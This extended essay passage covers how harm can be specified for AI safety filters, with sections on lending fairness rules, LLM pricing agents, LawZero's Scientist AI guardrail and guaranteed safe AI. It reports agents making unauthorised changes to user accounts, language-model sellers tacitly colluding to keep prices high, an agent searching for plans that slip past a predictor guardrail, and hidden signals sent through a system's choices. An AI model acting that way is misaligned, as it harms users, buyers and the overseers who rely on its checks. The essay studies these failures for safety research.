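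Watching the agent doesn't solve this either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The paper shows that an observer can bound how much harm the system expects to cause but generally can't determine the amount. Two agents could therefore behave identically in every test and disagree about whether treatment 2 kills people who would have lived.

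For software agents, designers can sometimes check whether the user authorised a change instead of working out what would have happened without it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading language models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and automatically checks each run's record for unauthorised changes. Agents made such changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, including 38.8% of the runs where the request was ambiguous and 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal.

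Such a check suits a failure set because it depends only on the request and the record. But permission doesn't rule out harm. If 100 patients consent to treatment 2, it will still kill about ten who would have lived without it.

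## Loans and prices that do harm only across many people

Each death caused by treatment 2 results from one decision about one patient, even if nobody can tell which deaths it caused. Other harms appear only when somebody adds up many decisions. A bank can follow a fairness rule on every loan and still lower the average credit score of the group the rule was meant to help. Two shops can together overcharge all their customers even though each charges a price it could lawfully choose alone.

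### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending changes borrowers' credit scores. In their simulations, a score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If p is her chance of repaying, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average when her chance of repaying is 2/3. If her chance is 60%, the loan lowers her score by 15 points on average.

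Suppose the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, its expected profit is 5p − 4, so a bank that cares only about profit lends only when p is above 0.8. It therefore turns away everyone whose score would be expected to fall if they got a loan.

A fairness rule called demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Suppose the smaller group has 100 people and the larger group has 400.

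| Group | People | Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10 | 90% | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| Smaller | 65 | 60% | −1 | −15 |
| Smaller | 25 | 40% | −2 | −60 |
| Larger | 300 | 95% | 0.75 | +63.75 |
| Larger | 100 | 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Without the rule, the bank lends to the top row of each group, and the smaller group's average score rises by 5.25 points. With the rule, the bank could cut approvals in the larger group to 10%, but it would lose most of its profit. Each extra percentage point of approvals adds four good loans in the larger group, worth 3 in total, and one bad loan in the smaller group, which costs 1. The bank therefore approves 75% of both groups, and the smaller group's average score falls by 4.5 points.

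Liu and colleagues found the same effect with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers. Lending purely for profit raised it, as did equal opportunity, a rule that requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, the bank was more cautious and none of the policies lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points.

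They also show that fairness rules work better when a bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, because the extra loans then go to people who can afford them. Their model assumes that a rejection leaves the applicant's score unchanged. *FairSense* (2025) instead describes a feedback loop in which rejected applicants apply elsewhere, the repeated credit checks lower their scores, and a policy that was fair at launch becomes unfair.

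A filter that evaluates one loan at a time could prevent the fall in the example by refusing every loan with p below 2/3. But if the bank must also keep approval rates equal, it can then approve only 10% of each group. That denies loans to 260 people in the larger group, who would have gained nearly 64 points each on average. A single application also doesn't contain the information needed to check whether the approval rates are equal.

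### A filter that counts approvals

Designers can write unequal approval rates as a failure set by adding counters to the state. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that counts the applicants and approvals in each of two groups. It overrides decisions where necessary so that the gap between the two approval rates is below a limit after a fixed number of applicants. In tests on four standard datasets, with 100 decisions per run, the gap was too large at the end of 44% of runs without the filter and none with it.

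That guarantee covers approval rates, not what happens to borrowers afterwards. In the invented example, the filter would enforce the rule that lowers the smaller group's scores. Cano and colleagues assume that past decisions don't change who applies next, and they leave such feedback to future work.

They also show that lending can be fair in each of two periods but unfair over both combined. Suppose 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first period, and the bank rejects them all. In the second period, 99 people from A and 1 from B apply, and the bank approves them all. The two groups have equal approval rates in each period, but overall the bank has approved 99 of 100 applicants from A and 1 of 100 from B. The bank can correct this by carrying the counts over from one period to the next, which kept the overall approval rates within the limit in every run of the researchers'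 tests.

The same arithmetic applies to two banks instead of two periods. Each bank's filter would measure equal approval rates, and neither filter would have the other bank's counts.

### Agents that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next decision. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

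Each unit cost 1 to supply. Firms that considered only the current round would settle on a price of 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price here, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two prompts. The average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69 with a prompt that included a reminder that lower prices sell more. Prices were even higher, and sometimes above the monopoly level, with a prompt that emphasized profit instead. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and the average price was 1.79.

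When prices are high, a firm can gain in the short run by undercutting its competitor. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms that both charge 1.92 earn about 34 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns about 41 in that round and the other earns about 17. The cut may not be profitable in the long run if the other firm responds by cutting its own price, and the agents sometimes warned of such price wars in their notes. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, and it set lower prices when the advice was to undercut the competitor.

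Later experimental results differ on how robust this is. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22% with two sellers and 36% with three, but by only 3% with five. Coordination broke down when language-model agents competed with an older kind of learning algorithm. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude or all four used Gemini, they captured 72% to 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. DeepSeek sellers captured 24%, and GPT sellers none. But the GPT sellers' prices had drifted above what a monopolist would charge, so a failure set based on sellers' profits would miss the harm to buyers.

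The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that saw summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the prompt and the model.

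### Why a filter on one agent is not enough

A shop that independently charges 1.79 would normally break no law. The price alone also doesn't show that anything is wrong, because with the same demand formula, 1.79 would be the competitive price if each unit cost both firms about 1.37 instead of 1. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could adopt such agents in good faith, perhaps after asking a chatbot whether it would collude and being told it wouldn't.

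A designer can still write the harm as a failure set, for example "both prices have been well above the competitive level for 50 rounds". The state must then include both firms' prices and costs and a count of rounds. Unlike the calendar assistant's leak, this harm can be defined without comparing the run to others that never happened. But a filter on one agent controls only that agent's price and has no access to the other firm's costs.

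That filter could cap its own firm's price at 1.47, which would also give the other firm a reason to charge less. The cap is an ordinary failure set for one agent, but it works well only if the number is right. If the firm's costs rose to 1.37, the same cap would leave it a margin of 0.10, while ordinary competition would allow about 0.42.

Two recent papers prove that a system made of safe agents can be unsafe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when they run alone but unsafe when they can send each other messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that some forbidden abilities require two others at once. If emptying a bank account takes both a password and a code sent to a phone, an agent with only the password can't do it, and neither can an agent with only the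 code, but the two together can. Neither paper shows that safe agents usually form unsafe systems.

### Holding the constraint at the level of the market

*Pandora's Toolbox* also observes that a system of agents is just a bigger agent. A defender of failure sets can therefore reply that someone who can see the whole market, such as a regulator or an online marketplace, should enforce the constraint at that level.

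*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a simulated market where two firms decide how much of two products to make. The firms can collude by each taking over one product. An automated overseer monitored the public record of quantities, prices and market shares. When it found signs of collusion, it could issue a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and firms could regain good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. Writing a ban on collusion into each agent's prompt produced no reliable improvement.

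The overseer penalises collusion but does not block it, so it is not a safety filter. It works only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. If collusion earns a firm an extra 10 per round and the overseer has a one-in-four chance of catching it, the penalty must be at least 40.

The result also depends on what the researchers measured. They graded collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market. If both firms instead produced a fifth less of every product than they would in a competitive market, prices would rise, but specialisation and market shares would stay the same, so the grade would be "no evidence" of collusion.

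To detect high prices directly, a regulator must know what the competitive price would be, which requires data on costs and demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes auditing each seller's own data instead. The test uses calibrated regret, which measures how much more a seller would have earned if, every time it charged a certain price, it had charged a different one. A firm that charges 1.92 against a competitor at 1.92 could have earned about 41 instead of 34 at another price, so its regret is high and it fails the test.

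Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that if sellers of identical goods all reduce this kind of regret to zero, their average profits fall to at most the margin of a single price step. In that market, a requirement on each seller guarantees a good result for everyone. This is the best reply to the claim that safety has to be checked for the system as a whole.

However, Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs. Two firms that charge 1.79 and behave as if each unit cost them 1.37 would look perfectly competitive, so the regulator would have to verify their costs.

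For loans, a regulator would have to pool approvals from every lender and follow the finances of applicants, including those turned down, for years. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) shows how to write the later effect on people as a constraint on the lending model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. Both approaches need a reliable prediction of how a loan will affect the borrower.

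### Who counts as harmed

Researchers who study sociotechnical systems (technology together with the people and institutions around it) object that better data would not settle what to measure. They think people decide in a particular context who counts as harmed and by which measure, and that a formula can't replace that decision.

The invented loan example supports them. Under the equal-approval rule, 75 people in the smaller group get loans. On average, 48 repay and their scores rise, while 27 default and their scores fall. Without the rule, only 9 people's scores rise and 1 person's falls. The rule lowers the group's average score, but it raises the scores of far more people than it lowers. Someone who used the loan to pay for an operation and then defaulted might also disagree that the loan harmed her.

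Cano and colleagues' own example has a similar ambiguity. A company in a bilingual country wants a balanced customer service team, which could mean equal numbers of speakers of each language or equal acceptance rates for applicants from each language group. The researchers' filter can enforce either measure. If 80 applicants speak one language, 20 speak the other and the company hires 20 people, the first measure requires 10 from each group and the second requires 16 and 4.

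Liu and colleagues accept part of the objection. They measure the change in a group's average score, leave individual outcomes to future work, and note that fairness depends on context. A defender of failure sets can answer that a bank or regulator has to choose some measure anyway, and that writing it down lets other people challenge it. That is a good reason to publish the specification, but the filter will enforce it even if the borrowers whose scores are at stake had no say in it.

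## A guardrail that estimates the probability of a harm named in words

A designer building a filter against unfair lending or high prices first has to turn the harm into variables, such as approval counts and competitors' costs. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, wants to skip that step. People would describe the harm in a sentence, and a system LawZero calls Scientist AI, trained only to make predictions, would estimate how much each proposed output raises the chance of that harm. Its developers were still building the system when Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it in November 2026, so the case for it rests on mathematics and argument for now.

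The main advantage of naming a harm in a sentence is that the sentence can cover harms that rules about actions miss. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guardrail with a computer-checked proof that it applies its formal rules correctly to an agent's tool calls. In one benchmark, no forbidden call got through. But the proof doesn't cover harm done by the text of a reply. The sentence "A user suffers severe psychological harm" covers harm from both replies and tool calls.

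### From a sentence to a decision

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a harmful event, H, as a statement chosen by the designers that a particular harmful outcome has occurred. The statement must be either true or false, so "red is the best colour" doesn't qualify. One example in the paper is that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is that a given number of initially healthy chatbot users have suffered severe mental-health harm.

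The predictor, Q, takes a question and a context and returns a probability. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world (the prior) and updating on the data. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody said something. For instance, it is true that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but the predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is doing so. The aim is to let people ask whether an output will cause harm and get an estimate of that probability rather than an imitation of what a person would say. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

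Before the system releases an output, the guardrail compares releasing it with abstaining:

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | context, release) − logit Q(H | context, abstain)}

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. The guardrail withholds the output if Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers set. The paper defines this rule for the predictor's own answers, but LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check what other AI systems say and do.

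### Choosing a threshold

Log-odds measure how much the odds multiply, so very different increases in risk can get similar scores.

| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it releases the output | Increase in percentage points | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 2.20 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 2.25, the guardrail would block the output in the first row and release the one in the second. Over 1,000 such cases, the first output would add 9 harms and the second would add 400.

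This scale suits rare catastrophes but works badly for common harms. If H is a pandemic, the hundredfold increase in the third row is alarming, but a limit of one percentage point would allow it. To stop an output from adding more than one percentage point to a 10% risk of a common harm, the designers need a threshold of about 0.11. When the risk is only 0.1%, the same threshold blocks any output that would add more than about 1 in 9,000 to the risk. Designers could set a different threshold for each harm, or add a separate limit in percentage points. Bengio and colleagues say only that the threshold should be conservative enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

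The second number to choose is a small floor for the probabilities. The log-odds of zero are infinite, so the paper replaces any probability below the floor with the floor itself. If the floor is 0.01%, both risks in the third row become 0.01% and the increase disappears. The floor therefore has to be lower than the smallest risk that matters.

### Keeping several readings open

Suppose H is "the user is seriously harmed". On a narrow reading, this means physical injury. On a broader one, it includes lasting psychological damage. A certain reply leaves the risk at 0.1% on the narrow reading but raises it from 0.1% to 10% on the broader one. If the predictor gives the broader reading a 30% chance of being the intended one, the estimated risk is

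0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.07%

The log-odds increase by about 3.5, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the reply, even though the predictor assigns a higher probability to the narrow reading. Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it. Uncertainty about what the words mean then raises the estimated risk, without anyone having to settle the meaning first.

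The protection depends on how much weight the predictor gives the broader, dangerous reading. If it gives that reading only a 1% chance, the estimated risk is about 0.2%, the log-odds rise by 0.7, and the guardrail releases the reply. An earlier description of the system, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), uses a stricter test, the probability that an output violates at least one plausible reading. Here that probability would be at least 10%, if the broader reading counts as plausible.

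A stricter test also blocks more harmless or useful outputs. *SpecEval* (2025) used a language model to judge whether other models followed their developers' published rules. One of OpenAI's rules requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm and to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if improper. In one example, the judge marked every model as breaking this rule for explaining how to perform CPR.

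### When abstaining is dangerous

Suppose somebody asks for CPR instructions because a relative's heart has stopped. If H is "the patient dies", the risk might be 95% if the assistant abstains and 90% if it answers. Answering lowers the risk, so Δ is zero and the guardrail releases the instructions. If H is "the assistant's advice injures somebody", abstaining carries no risk and answering may lead to a broken rib, so the guardrail withholds the instructions. A designer who wrote the second description of H probably did not have this case in mind.

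Bengio and colleagues say their rule assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice. Where abstaining is itself risky, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action or policy, but they don't specify one. Withholding an output doesn't stop a car moving at 20 m/s, and the Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian while carrying out a default that was supposed to reduce risk. Designers of a Scientist AI guardrail for agents would therefore still need a fallback policy that is safe in every situation where the guardrail might use it.

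Like a safety filter, the rule also can't make the system act. A system that always abstains adds no risk by this measure.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The predictor's uncertainty can be about how the world works as well as what a sentence means. In the earlier essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio listed confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things people can't risk from a superintelligent AI. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to limit the true risk without knowing which theory of the world is right.

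The paper describes a hypothetical committee whose members all have theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail needs a way to select which theories to consider.

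| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The guardrail considers the theories in order, starting with the most probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least k times the combined probability of that theory and all the theories before it. With k = 0.1, it keeps A and B and acts on a prediction of 2%. With k = 0.05, it also keeps C and acts on C's prediction of 30%. With k = 0.005, it also keeps D and acts on a prediction of 90%. The average prediction of all four theories, weighted by their probabilities, is 4.8%.

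According to the theorem, if k is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept. The true theory generated the data, so the data are unlikely to lower its probability much. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above k, so the guardrail keeps the theory.

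This holds even if the kind of data changes over time. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works once there are enough of them. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted risk and acts on the theory with the highest product, which is C in the table. The theorem gives no number for how many observations are enough.

The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls, a guardrail with a very small k rejected almost every pull, which prevented most explosions but kept earnings low. With k close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a pull and the machine often exploded. With k between these extremes, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large k, it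 also usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### Whether the true theory is on the list

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. In the slot-machine test, the researchers could be certain of this because they had built the machine and the list together. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 paper, objects that nobody can check this assumption for a system in the open world. To show that the list contains a theory that is right about harm, developers would have to show that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

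Bengio and colleagues stated the assumption openly and noted that if the true theory is missing, the probability concentrates on the theories closest to it. But a theory can be close to the truth on nearly all the data and still be badly wrong about a rare harm, so I don't think this is enough to make the bound hold.

The 2026 paper makes the assumption more plausible by letting the list include any causal model that people can express in language, mathematics or code. It also gives theories with shorter descriptions exponentially higher prior probabilities. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that needs 100 bits starts at about 10⁻³⁰, and k must be smaller still. The guardrail would then keep some very improbable theories, and one of them may predict disaster from almost anything. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution as an open problem.

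The 2026 guardrail avoids the problem because it uses the predictor's single estimate, which averages over theories instead of following the most cautious one. The average can still be cautious when the background risk is low. If a theory with a probability of 1% predicts a 90% chance of harm and the other theories predict 0.1%, the average is 1%, which is 2.3 higher in log-odds than the other theories' estimate. If the other theories predict 10%, the average is only 10.8%, an increase of less than 0.1 in log-odds.

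### What the 2026 theorem covers

The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the danger that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, compared with always abstaining. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

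Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their chatbot example, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be much larger, because a predictor with one false belief, such as that cutting a user off from friends is harmless, might make all 10,000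 mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't establish it on their own.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or agents that developers build on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

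The theorem also defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the real world. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a perfect predictor will miss it. For treatment 2, designers could write H as "a patient dies who would have lived untreated", but the trial data can't determine how common such deaths are, so the estimate would depend on the prior.

The 2024 paper describes a similar problem with records of harm. Under one theory, the data show when harm occurs, and under another, they show when somebody records it. Both theories predict the same data until the recording fails, so the data can't favour the first. A guardrail that keeps both theories can still block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

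### Can a predictor learn what causes harm?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that data alone can't identify the correct causal model, so a system has to act or rely on causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The 2026 design also uses data from medical studies and experiments, so the predictor can learn from actions that other people took. This answers much of the objection, except for actions that nobody has tried.

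The network may also contain information about a hazard that its stated probability doesn't reflect. Researchers call the problem of getting at such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* says that his approach doesn't fully solve this problem, but that people can trust the system when it expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This is enough for a guardrail if the missing knowledge leaves the predictor uncertain, since uncertainty raises the estimated risk, but not if the predictor confidently reports a low risk. The 2026 paper concedes that beliefs the system can't put into words could stay hidden, and relies on the argument that coordinated underestimates are rare.

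### Comparison with a safety filter

A sentence also defines a set, the possible histories in which it is true, but nobody has to describe the set's boundary in measurable variables. Designers still have to choose the sentence, and a guardrail against psychological harm won't cover a user's bankruptcy. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H an important and very difficult normative question and don't try to resolve it.

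This guarantee is weaker than invariance, because a safe decision now doesn't ensure that a safe one will be available later. The total risk can also grow while each output stays below the threshold, as with the chatbot filter that limited the risk over one stretch of conversation at a time.

Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that the whole deployment would stay within the limit if the predictor were perfect. One of their suggestions is to divide a total risk budget among the outputs. If the increases add up, a budget of 1 in log-odds split equally among 100 outputs allows each to add 0.01. An output that raised a risk from 10% to 10.1% would exceed its share, so the predictor would have to tell those two risks apart.

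In exchange, the approach avoids the limits on exact enforcement that Amer and colleagues proved, because it promises only a low probability of harm.

The predictor takes the place of the car's equations of motion, but it must be very capable because it has to foresee every consequence of an AI system's actions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks. The 2026 paper's general answer is that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to be honest.

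That separation creates another difficulty, because the part that acts may learn to exploit the predictor's errors. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. The 2026 paper argues that with enough training, confident mistakes become rare among the questions that come up in use. But an agent changes which questions come up when it searches for plans the guardrail will allow. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 30,000 harmful plans has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

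## Guaranteed Safe AI and the attempt to write safety as mathematics

LawZero's guardrail relies on a predictor to work out what a sentence about harm means. A more ambitious proposal is for people to write the meaning down as mathematics and then prove that an AI system complies with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio of LawZero and Joseph Halpern, who helped develop the definition of harm based on a default utility.

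"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing alone can't provide the assurance that society expects of aircraft and nuclear power plants, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. As with a safety filter, nobody has to understand the AI system itself.

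For the braking car, the equations of motion are the world model and "the gap never falls below zero" is the specification. The proof is the argument that full braking always keeps the car in the safe set. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this method to household robots, medical advice, data centres and the climate.

The proof applies only to the model, so they suggest allowing for the model's errors. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. The probability that it does so in the real world is then at least

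(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, this lower limit falls to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One remedy is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

A specification can be more than a failure set. It can include hyperproperties, such as the rule that a calendar assistant's answers must not depend on a secret, and counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without treatment. The proof that no failure set fits the calendar assistant therefore doesn't apply to the proposal. But the world model has to supply the comparison, and the trial data for treatment 2 can't determine it.

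### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
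| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit in full |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

The braking car's failure set belongs at level 3. A logical rule that used the Skittles classifier to define "spill" would be at level 4, and a sentence given to LawZero's predictor is closest to level 2. Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, for example to keep a drone within a safe region.

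Harm is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the designer would need a very detailed world model. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. They also call harm a "vague predicate", because people disagree about borderline cases.

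A measurable substitute for harm can fail too. The number of complaints might track harm well until an AI system learns to prevent complaints without preventing harm. For a formal definition of harm, the paper cites Beckers and colleagues, whose account requires somebody to choose the default level of well-being.

The paper's examples of specifications vary in precision. For a system that translates programs between programming languages, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined.

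### Whether harm to people can be formalised

Critics of the proposal accept that formal verification works in closed, well-understood domains. They object that the proposal's advocates cite those domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite much more open-ended threats, such as manipulation or new pathogens, to show that guarantees are necessary.

To prove that a chatbot's reply won't misinform anybody, a designer would have to model the person who receives it and everyone who might see it later. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Manipulation raises the same problem as the chatbot filter, because if the designer allows for enough human reactions to be sure of including the real one, there may be no safe reply left.

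The critics see the same problem in biology. Predicting from first principles whether a new virus would make people ill could require simulating the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, whereas a human body contains about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders reply that for a bounded task, a designer doesn't need a general definition of harm, only a set of states that the system must not enter, which can include some harmless ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A synthesiser can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating their effects on the body. It would miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, but a laboratory could instead allow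 only sequences from an approved list.

A bounded task can also limit manipulation without defining it. Suppose an AI system schedules power stations and has to prove both that its schedule meets the requirements and that no other schedule does. It can then only give that schedule or decline, so its choice can convey at most one bit of information. If 1,024 schedules were acceptable, the choice between them could convey 10 bits, which might be enough for a short hidden signal. A designer can limit the number of bits without knowing what the signal would mean. This doesn't work for a companion chatbot, because there is no uniquely correct reply to someone who has had a bad day.

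The defenders also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some statement of what is acceptable. If the statement is explicit, regulators and the public can inspect and challenge it. This is an advantage over preferences hidden in a neural network, but it doesn't make harm easier to define.

The defenders are right about bounded tasks, but as the critics point out, these tasks don't include all the threats that motivated the proposal. The gap between those tasks and the harms people worry about may grow as people ask for more to count as harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to extend safety engineering beyond physical damage to the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms.

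### Why most software has no complete specification

Complete specifications are rare even for ordinary software. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research company Galois, argues that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Engineers have already verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems). These systems have clear boundaries, and their designers and users broadly agree on what the systems should do.

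Dodds thinks most software is different. He doubts that anyone today could write a precise and coherent specification for a web browser or a word processor. His main example is the PDF format, which Galois spent several years trying to formalise for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

PDF has a well-maintained public standard, but many documents don't follow it. Users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, the researchers couldn't classify most of the files as either good or bad. Their finished specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what the researchers thought they should do.

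Dodds reports a similar problem with clients. When he asks whether a system should allow a certain behaviour, they often answer that they have never thought about it. In such cases nobody has yet decided what they want, so there is no specification to discover. He thinks AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. If it does, he expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck.

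This is a strong objection to specifications at levels 6 and 7, since better proof tools don't remove it. It is weaker against failure sets, which don't have to describe everything a system should do. Dodds himself gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program won't cause memory errors, whatever else the program does. Engineers can forbid a PDF reader from corrupting memory without deciding what counts as a PDF.

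Some specifications may also be too long to write. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines of code to specify, and names translation and drafting emails as extremely hard to specify. Others go out of date. Dodds's clients, for example, sometimes explain a mismatch by saying that they changed the system six months ago. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes this weakness to keeping a specification fixed, not to specification itself.

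### Young's impossibility argument

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, uses information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) to argue more generally that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm is "necessarily incomplete".

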